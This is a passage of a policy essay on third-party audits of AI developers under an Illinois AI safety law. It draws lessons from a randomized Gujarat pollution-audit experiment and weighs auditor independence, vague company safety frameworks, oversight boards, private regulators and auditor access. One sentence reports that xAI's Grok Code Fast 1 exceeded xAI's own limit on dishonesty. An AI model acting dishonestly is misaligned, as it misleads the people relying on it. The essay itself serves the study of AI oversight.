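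But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors could not have taken all the required measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. With the state regulator, they randomly divided 473 plants into 240 that kept the ordinary system and 233 that got a new one with four changes:

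- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the auditor's fee depended on accuracy and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Under the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest firms.

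In response, the plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the usual variation between readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties.

These results show how much the hiring arrangement can affect the value of a clean report. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all readings actually exceeded the limit and that auditors passed every reading within it.

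| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an auditor passes a reading within the limit | 100% | 100% |
| Chance that an auditor passes a reading over the limit | 29 ÷ 50 = 58% | 6 ÷ 50 = 12% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| Chance that a reading is within the limit, after a pass | 63% | 89% |

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they cannot tell which mattered most. They argue that the changes support each other. For example, a well-paid auditor whom nobody checks could still take a bribe, and one who is checked but needs to be rehired still gains from a reputation for leniency. They also caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Pollution is easier to recheck than AI safety, since two engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings, while two experts may disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate.

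Even so, the comparison is uncomfortable for Illinois.

| | Gujarat, ordinary system | Gujarat, new system | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Random assignment | The AI company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The AI company |
| Who repeats some of the work | Usually nobody | Independent engineers | Nobody, unless the state chooses to |
| Limit on rehiring the same auditor | Three years in a row | Not needed | None |

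Illinois's ban on payments that depend on an audit's result helps, but it does not stop a company from replacing an auditor after an unfavourable report. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may soften their findings to win future work or keep their access. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards payment arrangements that do not make auditors dependent on the companies they audit.

The Illinois Act already makes large developers share the state's costs of administering it. With an amendment, the state could collect auditors' fees in the same way, choose the auditors from an approved list and pay a different team to repeat a few tests each year. A sincere company would lose little apart from some control over the timetable.

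### Auditing an empty promise

Gujarat's auditors compared their readings with numerical limits set by the government, but an Illinois auditor will mostly check a company against the company's own framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the audits confirm companies' "compliance with their own standards". If those standards are weak, even a well-paid and honest auditor will have to pass a company that meets them.

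xAI's frameworks show how this could happen. In the version of June 2026, xAI promises to release a model only if it judges the risks "acceptable". An auditor could confirm that someone at xAI had made that judgement, but could hardly find that xAI had broken the promise. Under the version of August 2025, an auditor would have found a breach within a week, because Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded the limit on dishonesty.

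Audits could therefore make frameworks worse by encouraging companies to write vague limits, since only precise ones expose them to an unfavourable report and a fine. Illinois requires companies to publish and justify material changes to a framework within 30 days, which lets the public see when a company weakens its framework but does not prevent the company from doing so.

An audit of this kind can still reveal that a company is breaking even an easy promise, and the assessment of internal controls does not depend entirely on how the company words its framework. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to judge companies against industry best practice. An auditor could do this by using SaferAI's best-of-peers comparison to report safeguards that a competitor has promised but the company lacks. However, a company can comply with the Act without matching its competitors.

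A more thorough remedy could follow the example of accounting. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, not the companies themselves, writes the rules American companies use to measure their profits, and auditors check the companies' accounts against those rules. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise the auditors.

Brundage and colleagues want AI to have an equivalent of the oversight board. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards, and it could inspect audits, have a different auditor repeat an audit, and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Many of its directors would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, to limit the influence of both.

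This would probably make auditors more careful, but it would not fix empty standards, because it governs how auditors work and not what companies must achieve. AI also needs an equivalent of the accounting rules. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing regulations contain few substantive standards and do not recommend a particular way to create them. They also warn that standards usually take years to update, while AI changes within months. A standard-setter could deal with this by keeping the goal constant, such as preventing the theft of model weights, and revising the tests more often.

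Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments decide what outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one, so regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. In a related proposal, the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* calls for independent bodies to test AI products against a level of acceptable risk that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would set with other agencies and experts. The article distinguishes this from "an audit of whether a lab lived up to its word".

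Both proposals answer the objection, since the company would no longer set its own standard. But private regulators that compete for clients could do so by being lenient, as Gujarat's auditors did. The government would have to notice the leniency and withdraw their licences, which is difficult when the outcome it wants to prevent is a rare catastrophe. A private regulator whose clients have never caused a disaster may be skilled or just lucky. Rechecks would help here too. A government laboratory could try known attacks on a sample of approved models and compare the results with the private regulator's reports.

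### Too few auditors and too little access

The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objected to the Illinois bill on the grounds that no infrastructure for credible audits existed there or anywhere else. Existing reviews show that this was somewhat overstated, but few organisations have done them, and the deeper audits need people who understand AI evaluation, computer security, corporate governance and sometimes biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists for each part, and suggest training academics, many of whom have the technical skills and do not work for an AI company.

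Independence rules further shrink the pool of potential auditors, because many experts own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly, but let other team members take part if they disclosed their holdings.

Rules about an auditor's income are hard to apply in such a small industry. In other fields, a common test is whether one client provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's revenue. A firm that earned all its income from equal fees paid by AI developers would need at least ten clients to keep each at 10% or below. With about a dozen leading developers, only one such firm could meet the test, and it would have almost no competitors. Auditors could take on other work, or regulators could accept a higher limit. Paying auditors from a central fund would be simpler, because no auditor would depend on a particular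 developer for its income.

Good auditors also need enough time and access. Ben Snyder of the advocacy group Encode told StateScoop that outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident got limited access to company information and only a few days for their review. Illinois improves on this by giving auditors a legal right to the materials they need, but a company may make them read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking. These precautions are reasonable for the details of a weapons test, but they would mainly slow the auditor down if a company applied them to ordinary meeting records.

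Audits also go out of date. OpenAI released at least three major models between February and September 2026, so an audit that ended in January would have covered none of them. Brundage and colleagues propose that a favourable finding should lapse or drop to a lower level when a material change undermines it, much as a defence contractor's conditional status expires. Matters that change more slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release, could wait for a yearly review.

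The Illinois Act requires auditors to describe the information they reviewed, but not to list what they asked for and did not get. Brundage and colleagues want reports to disclose refusals. They also want auditors to do as financial auditors do and draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company withholds evidence without adequate justification. An honest company with a real secret could explain the refusal or offer another way to check the same fact, such as letting one member of the audit team read the document under supervision.
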